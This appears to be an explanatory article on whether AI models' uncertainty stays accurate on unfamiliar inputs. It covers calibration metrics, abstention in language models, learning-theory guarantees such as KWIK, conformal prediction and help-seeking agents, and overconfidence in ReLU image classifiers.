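# Uncertainty generalisation: do AI models recognise when they should be unsure?

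## What does it mean for a model's uncertainty to generalise?

A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples and applies them to new inputs. If its outputs on those inputs are mostly right, researchers say that the model generalises. Many models also indicate how sure they are, for example by giving a probability with an answer, hedging, or refusing to continue. Uncertainty generalisation is the extent to which a model's uncertainty stays accurate on inputs unlike those in its training data. The term appears in Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

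Their example is a self-driving car that was trained in San Francisco and first encounters snow while driving in Boston in winter. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it receives in use. The snowy street is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the San Francisco data.

We can ask whether the car still drives well in the snow, and whether its confidence falls if it drives badly, so that it slows down or gives control to a human. Its confidence may not match how well it drives. The car might cope with the snow but have low confidence throughout, which is a nuisance, or it might skid while still as confident as it was in California, which is dangerous.

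In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an early large comparison of methods, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) say that a model's accuracy will probably drop as inputs drift away from the training data. Ideally, its predictions become correspondingly less certain, so that people relying on them can allow for the drop. They separate two kinds of shift. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories) trained to read handwritten digits might receive a rotated 7, which is harder to read but still a 7. It might also receive a letter, in which case none of its ten possible answers is right. Accuracy has no useful meaning for the letter, so one can only check whether the model's confidence is low.

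Even a well-trained model may need to recognise when it should be unsure. Plaut gives a reason in the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients, and in use it finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even good, and the training data are consistent with all three. The robot's developers could add vases to the data, but they cannot add everything that might be on a counter. The robot has no way to work out whether breaking the vase would be bad, but it could recognise that it doesn't know.

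### Two kinds of uncertainty

The robot's uncertainty about the vase is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more information could reduce it. Someone could remove it by telling the robot what it needs to know. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and more information does not reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance. A dictionary would show that "kichwa" means head, but nothing can settle the coin question before the coin lands.

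A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the distinction hardly matters to someone who must predict immediately. It matters a good deal to someone who can wait, look something up or decline to predict, and responding sensibly to an unfamiliar input requires those options.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than the coin example implies. Two categories may overlap on the features a model receives but separate cleanly once it receives one more, so what looked like chance was due to missing information. *Position* (2025), an essay on language-model agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser), argues that one number for each kind of uncertainty is too coarse for systems that interact over several turns. The rough distinction is enough here. An unfamiliar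 input is one about which a model's training gave it little usable information, and the uncertainty it should produce is epistemic.

### Calibration and discrimination

A classifier gives each category a score, the scores add up to one, and people usually treat the highest score as the model's confidence. Rudner and Toner explain why that number should not be trusted without checking. Training aims at accurate outputs and does little to ensure that an answer scored at 99.9% is more likely to be right than one scored at 95%. Also, a model that reads handwritten zip codes must divide 100% among the ten digits even when the picture shows a squashed bug.

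We therefore need to measure whether a model's confidence scores can be trusted, which involves two separate properties. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their actual values.

Suppose a model answers 100 familiar questions, gets 90 right and has a mean confidence of 0.90. Its calibration gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. It then answers 100 unfamiliar questions and gets 60 right, with a mean confidence of 0.85. The gap is now 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, and anyone who relied on the model's confidence would expect 15 mistakes and get 40. Its confidence did fall, but only by 0.05, a sixth of the 0.30 drop in accuracy.

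The usual summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). As *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Binning reveals errors that cancel out in an overall mean. If half of the familiar answers had confidence 1.0 and half had 0.8, and both halves were 90% right, mean confidence would still equal accuracy, but the ECE would be 0.10. On the unfamiliar set the ECE is at least 0.25, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, because cancellation can only make that gap smaller than the ECE.

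If the model gives every unfamiliar question a confidence of exactly 0.60 and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is zero. But its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of the 100 answers to believe, because it is the same for the 60 right answers and the 40 wrong ones. Ovadia and colleagues call such predictions "perfectly calibrated but uninformative".

The problem shows up in AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the standard measure of discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, of one right answer and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets you would win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking. If confidence is constant, every bet is a tie, which counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5.

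Conversely, a model's confidence can be badly calibrated but still separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut imagines a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its answers at 0.8 are never right, but a threshold between the two values would separate right from wrong perfectly.

A third measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses it as the main metric because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. For the 100 unfamiliar questions, of which the model answered 60 correctly, the measures are as follows.

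| Confidence on the unfamiliar questions | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 for every answer | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.303 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 when right, 0.80 when wrong | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1.0 |

Plaut's imaginary model has the worst ECE of the three, and even its Brier score is slightly worse than the useless constant's. A decomposition from Ovadia and colleagues shows why. The Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty is the spread of the outcomes, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and is zero for the constant and 0.24 for Plaut's model in the last row. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so higher is worse. It is 0.262 for Plaut's model, which slightly outweighs the 0.24 reduction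 from its perfect ranking.

An operator who wanted to use these scores would instead choose the model in the last row. With a threshold at 0.85, it would answer 60 questions, decline 40 and make no mistakes. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, any threshold accepts all of its answers or none. Relabelling 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0 would also correct the last row's scores completely, but no relabelling can make a constant confidence rank some answers above others.

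But each of these repairs works only if someone has already checked answers from the unfamiliar set. A developer could not work out the right constant, 0.60, or the right threshold, 0.85, from the model's record on familiar questions. With enough marked examples from the new setting, a developer can measure the gap and adjust for it. Uncertainty generalisation is about how the model behaves before anyone has those examples.

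Pooling results from familiar and unfamiliar questions can also be misleading. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to every familiar question and 0.60 to every unfamiliar one, with 100 questions in each set. Its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones within either set, but its AUROC on the combined set is 0.70 because right answers come more often from the familiar set. The scores reflect that the unfamiliar questions are harder, which is useful, but they don't help identify which answers to those questions are wrong.

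### Unfamiliar relative to what?

For a digit classifier, "unfamiliar" has a fairly plain meaning because there is one training set, which researchers can inspect. A language model is trained in several stages. Developers pretrain it on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen sets of examples (also called post-training). Someone may then adjust its confidence scores using another set of questions with known answers. An input can be new relative to any one of these sets but not the others.

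Pretraining is the hardest to reason about. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the possibility that a supposedly new test set, or something very like it, was in the pretraining text. A drop in accuracy on that test would then reflect its distance from all the text the model was trained on, and a researcher who knew only the fine-tuning data would misjudge the size of the shift. Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot check. Partly for this reason, Plaut suggests treating uncertainty as a stand-in for shift.

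Broad pretraining makes many subjects more familiar to a model. But, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining text, then fail when the goal, the form of interaction or a hidden assumption changes. A request in ordinary words can still be new if it involves a tool that appeared last month or a law that has changed since the model was trained.

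Novelty relative to fine-tuning is easier to define than novelty relative to pretraining, because the datasets are smaller, but it is a different property. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) involves both. It sorted fine-tuning examples by whether the pretrained model already knew the fact, and it also tested the fine-tuned models on seven kinds of relation left out of the fine-tuning data. A question about one of those relations is OOD with respect to fine-tuning, but the model may have known the answer since pretraining. A question in a format that was common in fine-tuning may also be about a person so obscure that the model knows nothing about them.

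The last sense concerns the data used to calibrate the confidence scores, and here the model may need no new knowledge. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* gives a clear example.

In that 2026 work, the experimenters set a threshold for answering or declining on one multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro, and then applied it to another, ARC Challenge. Under the borrowed threshold, a Llama model answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% under a threshold set on ARC itself, and models from the Qwen and Gemma families answered none. The confidence signal failed to carry over, though it erred towards caution. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder failure with a learned correction to confidence scores, which carried over fairly well between two sets of trivia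 and science questions, but less well to or from a set about obscure people and things.

### Internal state, stated confidence and action

When a language model is asked a question that its training did not equip it to answer, its uncertainty might appear in its internal state, the activations (numbers) that pass between its layers. Researchers can try to estimate from these activations how likely the answer is to be correct by training a small classifier, called a probe. Uncertainty might also appear in the model's stated confidence, which is the probability or hedge it writes, or in its actions, when it declines to answer, looks something up, stops or hands the task over. The model also directly computes token probabilities, the chances it assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word, but most users never see them.

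Stated confidence takes several forms. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses short stories in which the evidence either settles a yes/no question or leaves it open. When the question is open, a model can express uncertainty by writing "might" instead of "is", giving a low score on a scale from 1 to 5, or replying that it does not know.

That last reply is also an action, since it takes the place of an answer. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as refusing to answer a query, and describe a spectrum from hedged answers to flat refusal. In the simplest scheme, a system abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. But they also list other reasons to abstain, including that the question may have no answer or that answering may cause harm. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may be certain of the chemistry,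 so the number of refusals is poor evidence about uncertainty.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured uncertainty in all three places in one experiment. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers recorded both token probabilities and stated confidence. The models then saw the same questions with an extra option to abstain, and low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the activations. Pushing them towards high confidence made the model abstain less, and pushing them towards low confidence made it abstain more. This is good evidence that the internal state drives the action, at least on this task. The activations also held information about confidence that neither token probabilities nor stated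 confidence fully conveyed. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

The three are only loosely linked, however. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 across four models and two question sets. Stated confidence on a ten-step verbal scale reached only 0.53 to 0.65, and it predicted whether the model would later keep its answer better than whether the answer was right. A model's stated confidence can therefore be consistent with its behaviour even when both are only weakly related to correctness.

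*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, although their internal representations remain informative. Conversely, an agent could write that it is unsure whether a command is safe and then run it. Testing only a model's stated confidence, its internal representations or its actions can therefore miss a success or failure in the others.

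### What "reliably" would have to mean

Plaut splits the practical problem into detecting distribution shift or uncertainty and deciding what to do after detecting it. He writes that researchers have studied detection widely in standard settings such as image classification, but less so in the agentic settings that he considers the most dangerous. Rudner and Toner (2024) made the broader claim that uncertainty generalisation as a whole was relatively underexplored. Plaut's claim has held up better, because work on confidence in language-model question answering has grown quickly since then. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, collected a core of 120 papers and found almost nothing about agents before 2024, a distinct wave in 2025 and rapid growth into 2026, though most work still concerns single questions and answers.

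The requirement is also stricter for agents. An early mistake affects every later step, and Lin and colleagues argue that a confidence score on the final result comes too late to prevent it. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong files at step three, an accurate confidence score of 40% at step twenty is of little help.

Good average calibration is not enough for safety-critical uses either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient, who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case and has little interest in the test's average reliability. In the worked example, if 99% of the system's cases are familiar and 1% are unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is 0.897 and its mean confidence is 0.8995. That overall gap of a quarter of a percentage point would pass almost any audit, but the gap on the unfamiliar cases is still 25 points.

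A useful claim of reliability would therefore specify the conditions it covers, since no method can detect every shift, and would report confident errors separately for the rare kinds of case where they do the most harm. It would also count false alarms. If the earlier model, which gives 0.60 to every unfamiliar question, declines anything below 0.70, it avoids all 40 mistakes but also loses all 60 right answers. That trade may be well worthwhile for a car that pulls over in its first snowstorm. But if a hospital installed a new scanner and its diagnostic model then declined every patient, the hospital would probably switch the safeguard off.

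## Can a learner be guaranteed to notice unfamiliar inputs?

A training set specifies what a learner should do only on the inputs it contains. Many functions fit the same examples but differ on other inputs, a problem called underdetermination. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes which of these functions a model learns to inductive biases, the preferences that come from the model's architecture, its optimiser and other design decisions.

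Suppose an input has three yes/no features, so there are eight possible inputs, and each is either safe or unsafe. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labelling them. After a learner has seen seven of the inputs with their labels, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. A learner that treats every rule as possible must therefore be unsure about every input it has not seen. To be sure about a new input, it needs a reason to exclude some of the rules, and that reason does not come from the examples.

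Plaut's coffee robot learned on an uncluttered counter and then finds a vase. Its training data do not determine whether breaking the vase would be bad, or even whether a vase is the kind of novelty that calls for doubt, and more data from uncluttered counters would not help. The robot might also find slightly dimmer light and a blue mug where all its training mugs were white. It cannot stop for every difference and still make coffee, but if it never stops, it may break the vase.

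Any guarantee that a learner will notice unfamiliar inputs therefore needs an assumption about how new inputs relate to old ones. Theorists have tried several such assumptions, and each guarantee can be relied on only when its assumption holds.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework called KWIK. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it learns the right answer. KWIK allows no wrong answers, whereas exams and benchmarks often reward lucky guesses. A good KWIK learner rarely says "I don't know".

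The simplest KWIK learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. It gives an answer when all the remaining hypotheses agree on it. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and is then given the correct answer, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so a learner that starts with eight hypotheses outputs "I don't know" at most seven times.

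Suppose the robot's counter can hold eight kinds of object, and exactly one kind is precious. There are eight hypotheses, one for each kind. The first kind the robot sees is precious under one hypothesis and harmless under the other seven, so the robot asks. If the first seven kinds turn out to be harmless, it asks about each of them and then knows without asking that the eighth is precious. If the third kind turns out to be precious, the robot never needs to ask again.

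But if two kinds of object were precious, the robot would find the first and then confidently break the second. Its guarantee holds only if the true rule is on its list, and if it isn't, the procedure may not reveal this in time.

Even with the right list, a learner that must never make a mistake may have to answer "don't know" many times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) analyses learners that are allowed a limited number of mistakes. With eight hypotheses that can disagree in any pattern, the best strategy has the following worst cases.

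| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" replies needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner always follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With one mistake allowed, the learner follows the majority unless the hypotheses split four against four. If it is wrong, at most three hypotheses remain, and two "I don't know" replies are enough to tell them apart. If the hypotheses do split evenly, it says "I don't know", which leaves four. It then follows the majority again, and a mistake would leave at most two, which it can tell apart with its one remaining "I don't know".

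Allowing a single mistake thus cuts the number of questions from seven to two, but that mistake may be a serious one. In the example of the counter, a robot that assumed every object was harmless would never ask anything and would make just one mistake, which would be to break the precious object.

The other difficulty is that a learner with a list of N hypotheses may have to reply "I don't know" N − 1 times. A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so a bound of N − 1 is useless.

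### Learning to detect another distribution

To detect an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a learner only has to recognise that it came from outside the training distribution, which looks easier than knowing the right answer. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that in several settings, no learner can be guaranteed to get close to the lowest error its hypothesis class allows for every possible OOD distribution, even with unlimited training data. These settings include cases where the training and OOD distributions can overlap.

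Suppose the training inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. After training, half the inputs come from that source and half from a second source the learner has never seen. If the second source produces numbers between 0.8 and 1, the best rule is to flag everything in that range as unfamiliar. This wrongly flags a fifth of the familiar inputs, for an overall error rate of 10%. If the second source produces numbers between 2 and 3, the best rule flags only those and makes no errors.

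The training data are identical in both cases, so the learner has to treat 0.9 the same way in both. If it flags the range from 0.8 to 1, its error is 10% in the second case, where zero was possible. If it doesn't, its error is 50% in the first case, where 10% was possible. More training examples between 0 and 1 would not help, however many there were.

Fang and colleagues found that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can still fail if there are infinitely many possible inputs. Detection becomes learnable under narrower conditions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite and the hypothesis class is rich enough to separate them in any way. With enough data, such a learner can in effect memorise every familiar input and flag the rest. This is of limited practical use because few real systems see the same input twice.

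### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction promises something more modest. It is a procedure that can be added to any model, and it outputs a set of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. For 90% coverage with an image classifier, it works like this:

1. The developer takes 99 labelled images that the model did not train on, called the calibration set.
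2. For each image, the developer computes a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. The 90th smallest of the 99 scores becomes the threshold.
4. For a new image, the procedure outputs every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is at or below the threshold, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the correct label (ties can only raise this).

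The argument holds even for a poor model, because a poor model gets high scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets larger. But the 100 images must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but calibration images from San Francisco and a new image from a Boston snowstorm are not.

Like average calibration, the guarantee can hide failures on rare inputs. If 1% of images are unfamiliar, coverage of 90.9% on the familiar ones and 0% on the unfamiliar ones still averages 90%.

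Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired the guarantee for one kind of shift. In a covariate shift the mix of inputs changes, but the relation between an input and its right answer stays the same. Their method weights each calibration example by the density ratio, which is how much more common such an input is in use than it was in training:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

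The threshold is then the smallest score t for which

Σ w(xᵢ) over examples with score ≤ t  ≥  0.9 · (Σ w(xᵢ) over all examples + w(x_new))

The new input's own weight appears on the right because its score is unknown and might be the highest of all.

Suppose 90 of 100 calibration images show streets by day and 10 show streets at night, as in the training data, but half the images in use will show night. Suppose also that night images always score higher (worse) than day images. Without weights, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest night score. This covers every day image but only one night image in eleven, so overall coverage is about 55%.

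The density ratio gives each day image a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each group has a total weight of 50. A new night image adds 5, bringing the total to 105, so the threshold must cover a weight of at least 0.9 × 105 = 94.5. All the day images and nine of the night images together weigh 95, which is enough. The new threshold covers nine in eleven night images, and overall coverage rises to 91%.

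Now suppose only one of the 100 calibration images was taken at night. Its weight is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the day images together also weigh 50. A new night image adds another 50, bringing the total to 150. The threshold must cover 135 of this, but the calibration images weigh only 100. No finite threshold is enough, so the procedure outputs every possible label, which is a sensible way to express ignorance.

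If the training distribution contains no night images, the density ratio for those images has a zero in its denominator. No calibration image can be weighted more heavily to compensate, so the guarantee no longer holds. The developer could add a rule to output every label whenever the training density is zero, but applying it requires recognising such inputs, which was the original problem.

The developer also has to know the density ratio. Unlabelled images from the new setting would help to estimate it, but the car meets its first snowy street before anyone has collected those images. A developer who had not thought of snow would leave every weight at 1, and the procedure would keep producing sets as if nothing had changed.

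### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Coverage guarantees count every miss equally, even though some of an agent's mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can't tell which is which. Most learning algorithms would try both, but an agent that tries the wrong one first can't undo it.

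The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward of a reference policy minus the agent's total reward. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that average regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps, T, grows. In "Heaven or Hell", an agent that guesses has regret of about T/2 on average, so its regret per step stays near 1/2 however large T gets.

Much of learning theory avoids this problem. Some results assume that the environment resets from time to time, or that every state can be reached from every other. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve after its past mistakes, so an agent in Hell counts as performing perfectly.

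Plaut and his co-authors instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what he or she would do in the current situation. They want both the agent's regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions to be sublinear, so that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor and gradually stops needing one. To save questions, the agent must reuse old advice in new situations. This requires an assumption called local generalisation:

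|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation s, m(s) is the mentor's action in s, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two situations. If the agent follows advice that the mentor gave in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most L times the distance. For example, if L = 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, the extra risk is at most 0.002.

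In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that with local generalisation alone, an agent in the worst case either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the next section from advice about the current one.

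Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. The agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections, so it must guess there, and it guesses wrongly about 450,000 times. By the proof's formula, each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e⁻¹¹, or 0.001%, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

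The mentor's policy must therefore also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class includes every possible assignment of two actions. That example has no limit on its VC dimension, because there can be any number of sections and each can go either way. The agent can succeed if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in one place. If an adversary picks the situations one by one, the agent can succeed under a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension.

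The algorithm runs an ordinary learner that proposes an action. It then looks at earlier situations in which the agent asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took that action, and finds the one nearest to the current situation. If the distance between the two is more than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The ordinary learner keeps the number of mistakes down, and the threshold keeps the added risk of each mistake below Lε.

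The 2024 result covered only avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper extended it to agents that must also earn reward while their actions change which situations they meet later. It showed that regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret in avoiding catastrophe. Because regret in avoiding catastrophe shrinks towards zero as T grows, the product still grows more slowly than T. Earlier regret guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, which would let an agent eventually ask about every one.

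The drawback is the number of questions the agent must ask. Both regret and questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions in one dimension, 530,000 in ten and 930,000 in a hundred. In ten dimensions, the agent would need 10²² steps to bring its questions down to a tenth of all steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that starting from an existing dataset could help considerably.

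The assumption about distance is harder to satisfy than it looks. Plaut's example is an X-ray that shows a spot 3 mm across. A spot of 3.1 mm probably carries a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalisation might fail for an encoding that records only size. He answers that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but to produce that encoding, someone has to know that the difference matters, or a training process has to detect that it does.

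The coffee robot has the same difficulty. If it measured the distance between camera images by comparing their pixels, a small vase might alter an image less than dimmer light would. The robot would then ask for help when the light dimmed, but knock over the vase without asking.

Dropping local generalisation altogether does not work either. If any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent must avoid every mistake, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell showed is impossible even with a finite VC dimension.

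### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may not be available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with a safe fallback. At each step, the agent either commits, by following a policy it already has, or abstains and receives a reward of 0. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. When the agent abstains, it does not find out what committing would have earned.

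They represent each input as a point in space. The origin is fully familiar, and committing there earns a positive reward. Distance from the origin measures how far out of distribution an input is relative to the policy's training data. The reward for committing is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes by at most L for each unit of distance, so it can't drop suddenly just outside the familiar region.

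Even so, an agent cannot safely learn anything about some inputs. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin. In one world committing always earns 1, and in another it earns 1 − LT. The agent can tell the two worlds apart only by committing at least once, and in the bad world it loses LT − 1 by doing so. If it never commits, it forgoes a total of T in the good world. Regret is linear in T either way, much as in "Heaven or Hell".

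For less extreme inputs, the algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small boxes and commits in each box until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. With a million steps, the radius is about 13.8, so the agent can lose at most about 14L on a single bad trial near the edge, which it can make up over the remaining steps. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret is sublinear.

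This agent gives unfamiliar inputs the benefit of the doubt inside the ball, but not when they lie far away. It learns by making mistakes it can recover from. Liaw and Plaut note that an error counts as irreparable in their model only for a fixed T, because a long enough future can make up for any finite loss. But a death or a destroyed ecosystem is irreparable however long the future is. The algorithm must also be given L and the amount of noise in the rewards, and the inputs cannot drift over time.

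The agent receives each input's distance from the origin as part of the problem and learns how its policy performs at different distances. It does not learn to notice unfamiliar inputs.

### What the guarantees take for granted

All of the positive results rely on information about how new inputs relate to old ones. KWIK needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Learnable OOD detection needs restrictions on the inputs and the hypothesis class, and weighted conformal prediction needs a density ratio. The help-seeking agent needs exact distances between situations and a class that contains the mentor's policy. The abstaining agent needs distances and a known limit on how fast rewards can fall.

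None of these is available in a usable form for large models. Their hypothesis classes are too large to list, and outsiders cannot compute a density ratio without the pretraining data. Even a developer with the data would have trouble estimating the density of a long document or a week of an agent's work. Distance is also hard to define, because instructions to delete a folder's temporary files and to delete the folder itself may differ by only two words but have very different consequences.

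Recent theory has removed some of the assumptions. The help-seeking agent does not have to know L or how its situations are encoded, provided that it can find the distance to the nearest relevant example. The abstaining agent does not need a mentor. But both agents still need a reliable measure of similarity, and Plaut and his co-authors compare their requirement to a perfect OOD detector, which they describe as a major open problem. AISI lists the related question of whether a method for supervising AI systems can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret, and knows of no earlier work on it.

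Plaut does not intend his algorithms for practical use and sees such theory as a guide for experiments. He asks whether standard OOD detectors are in effect computing distances in a suitable space. If they are, the theorems might apply, at least approximately, to systems that nobody designed with them in mind. No one has proved this for a trained network, so researchers have to test how its uncertainty behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

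## Do image classifiers become less confident on unfamiliar data?

Image classifiers are convenient for testing this because researchers can inspect their training sets and gradually blur, rotate or replace the test images. Two results about these networks seem to contradict each other. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer when an input is far enough from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions on unfamiliar images often move towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the image, which is usually cautious.

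### How both results can hold

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network sets negative numbers to zero between its layers and leaves positive ones unchanged. This divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the score for every category changes at a constant rate along a straight line. An input that moves outwards in a straight line therefore eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the leading scores grows in proportion to distance, unless those scores rise at the same rate.

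With two categories, the network's confidence depends only on the gap g between their scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If the gap grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance, confidence is 73% after 10 units, 99.3% after 50 and 99.995% after 100, even if no training example is near these inputs. The theorem describes what happens as distance grows without limit, but a photograph can only move a limited distance because every pixel has a maximum brightness. A sketch, a blurred face or an X-ray from a new scanner is far from the limit the theorem describes.

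The best guess that Kang and colleagues describe also has an exact definition. They call it the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the average training loss when the network must give the same output for every input:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, N is the number of examples and L is the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The best constant prediction then gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common categories, each gets 10%, which is the least confident prediction a ten-way classifier can make.

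Drifting towards the best constant prediction makes a network cautious only if that prediction has low confidence. Suppose that 90% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy and 10% show disease. The best constant prediction is then 90% "healthy", which has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%. If images from a new scanner were so unfamiliar that the network reverted to this constant completely, it would call every patient healthy with 90% confidence. If 10% of the new patients were ill, the network would be perfectly calibrated but would miss every ill patient. If half were ill, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 40 percentage points.

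Kang and colleagues propose a mechanism for the drift. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and activations from familiar images mostly lie along them. Activations from unfamiliar images lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The biases, which do not depend on the image, then dominate the output.

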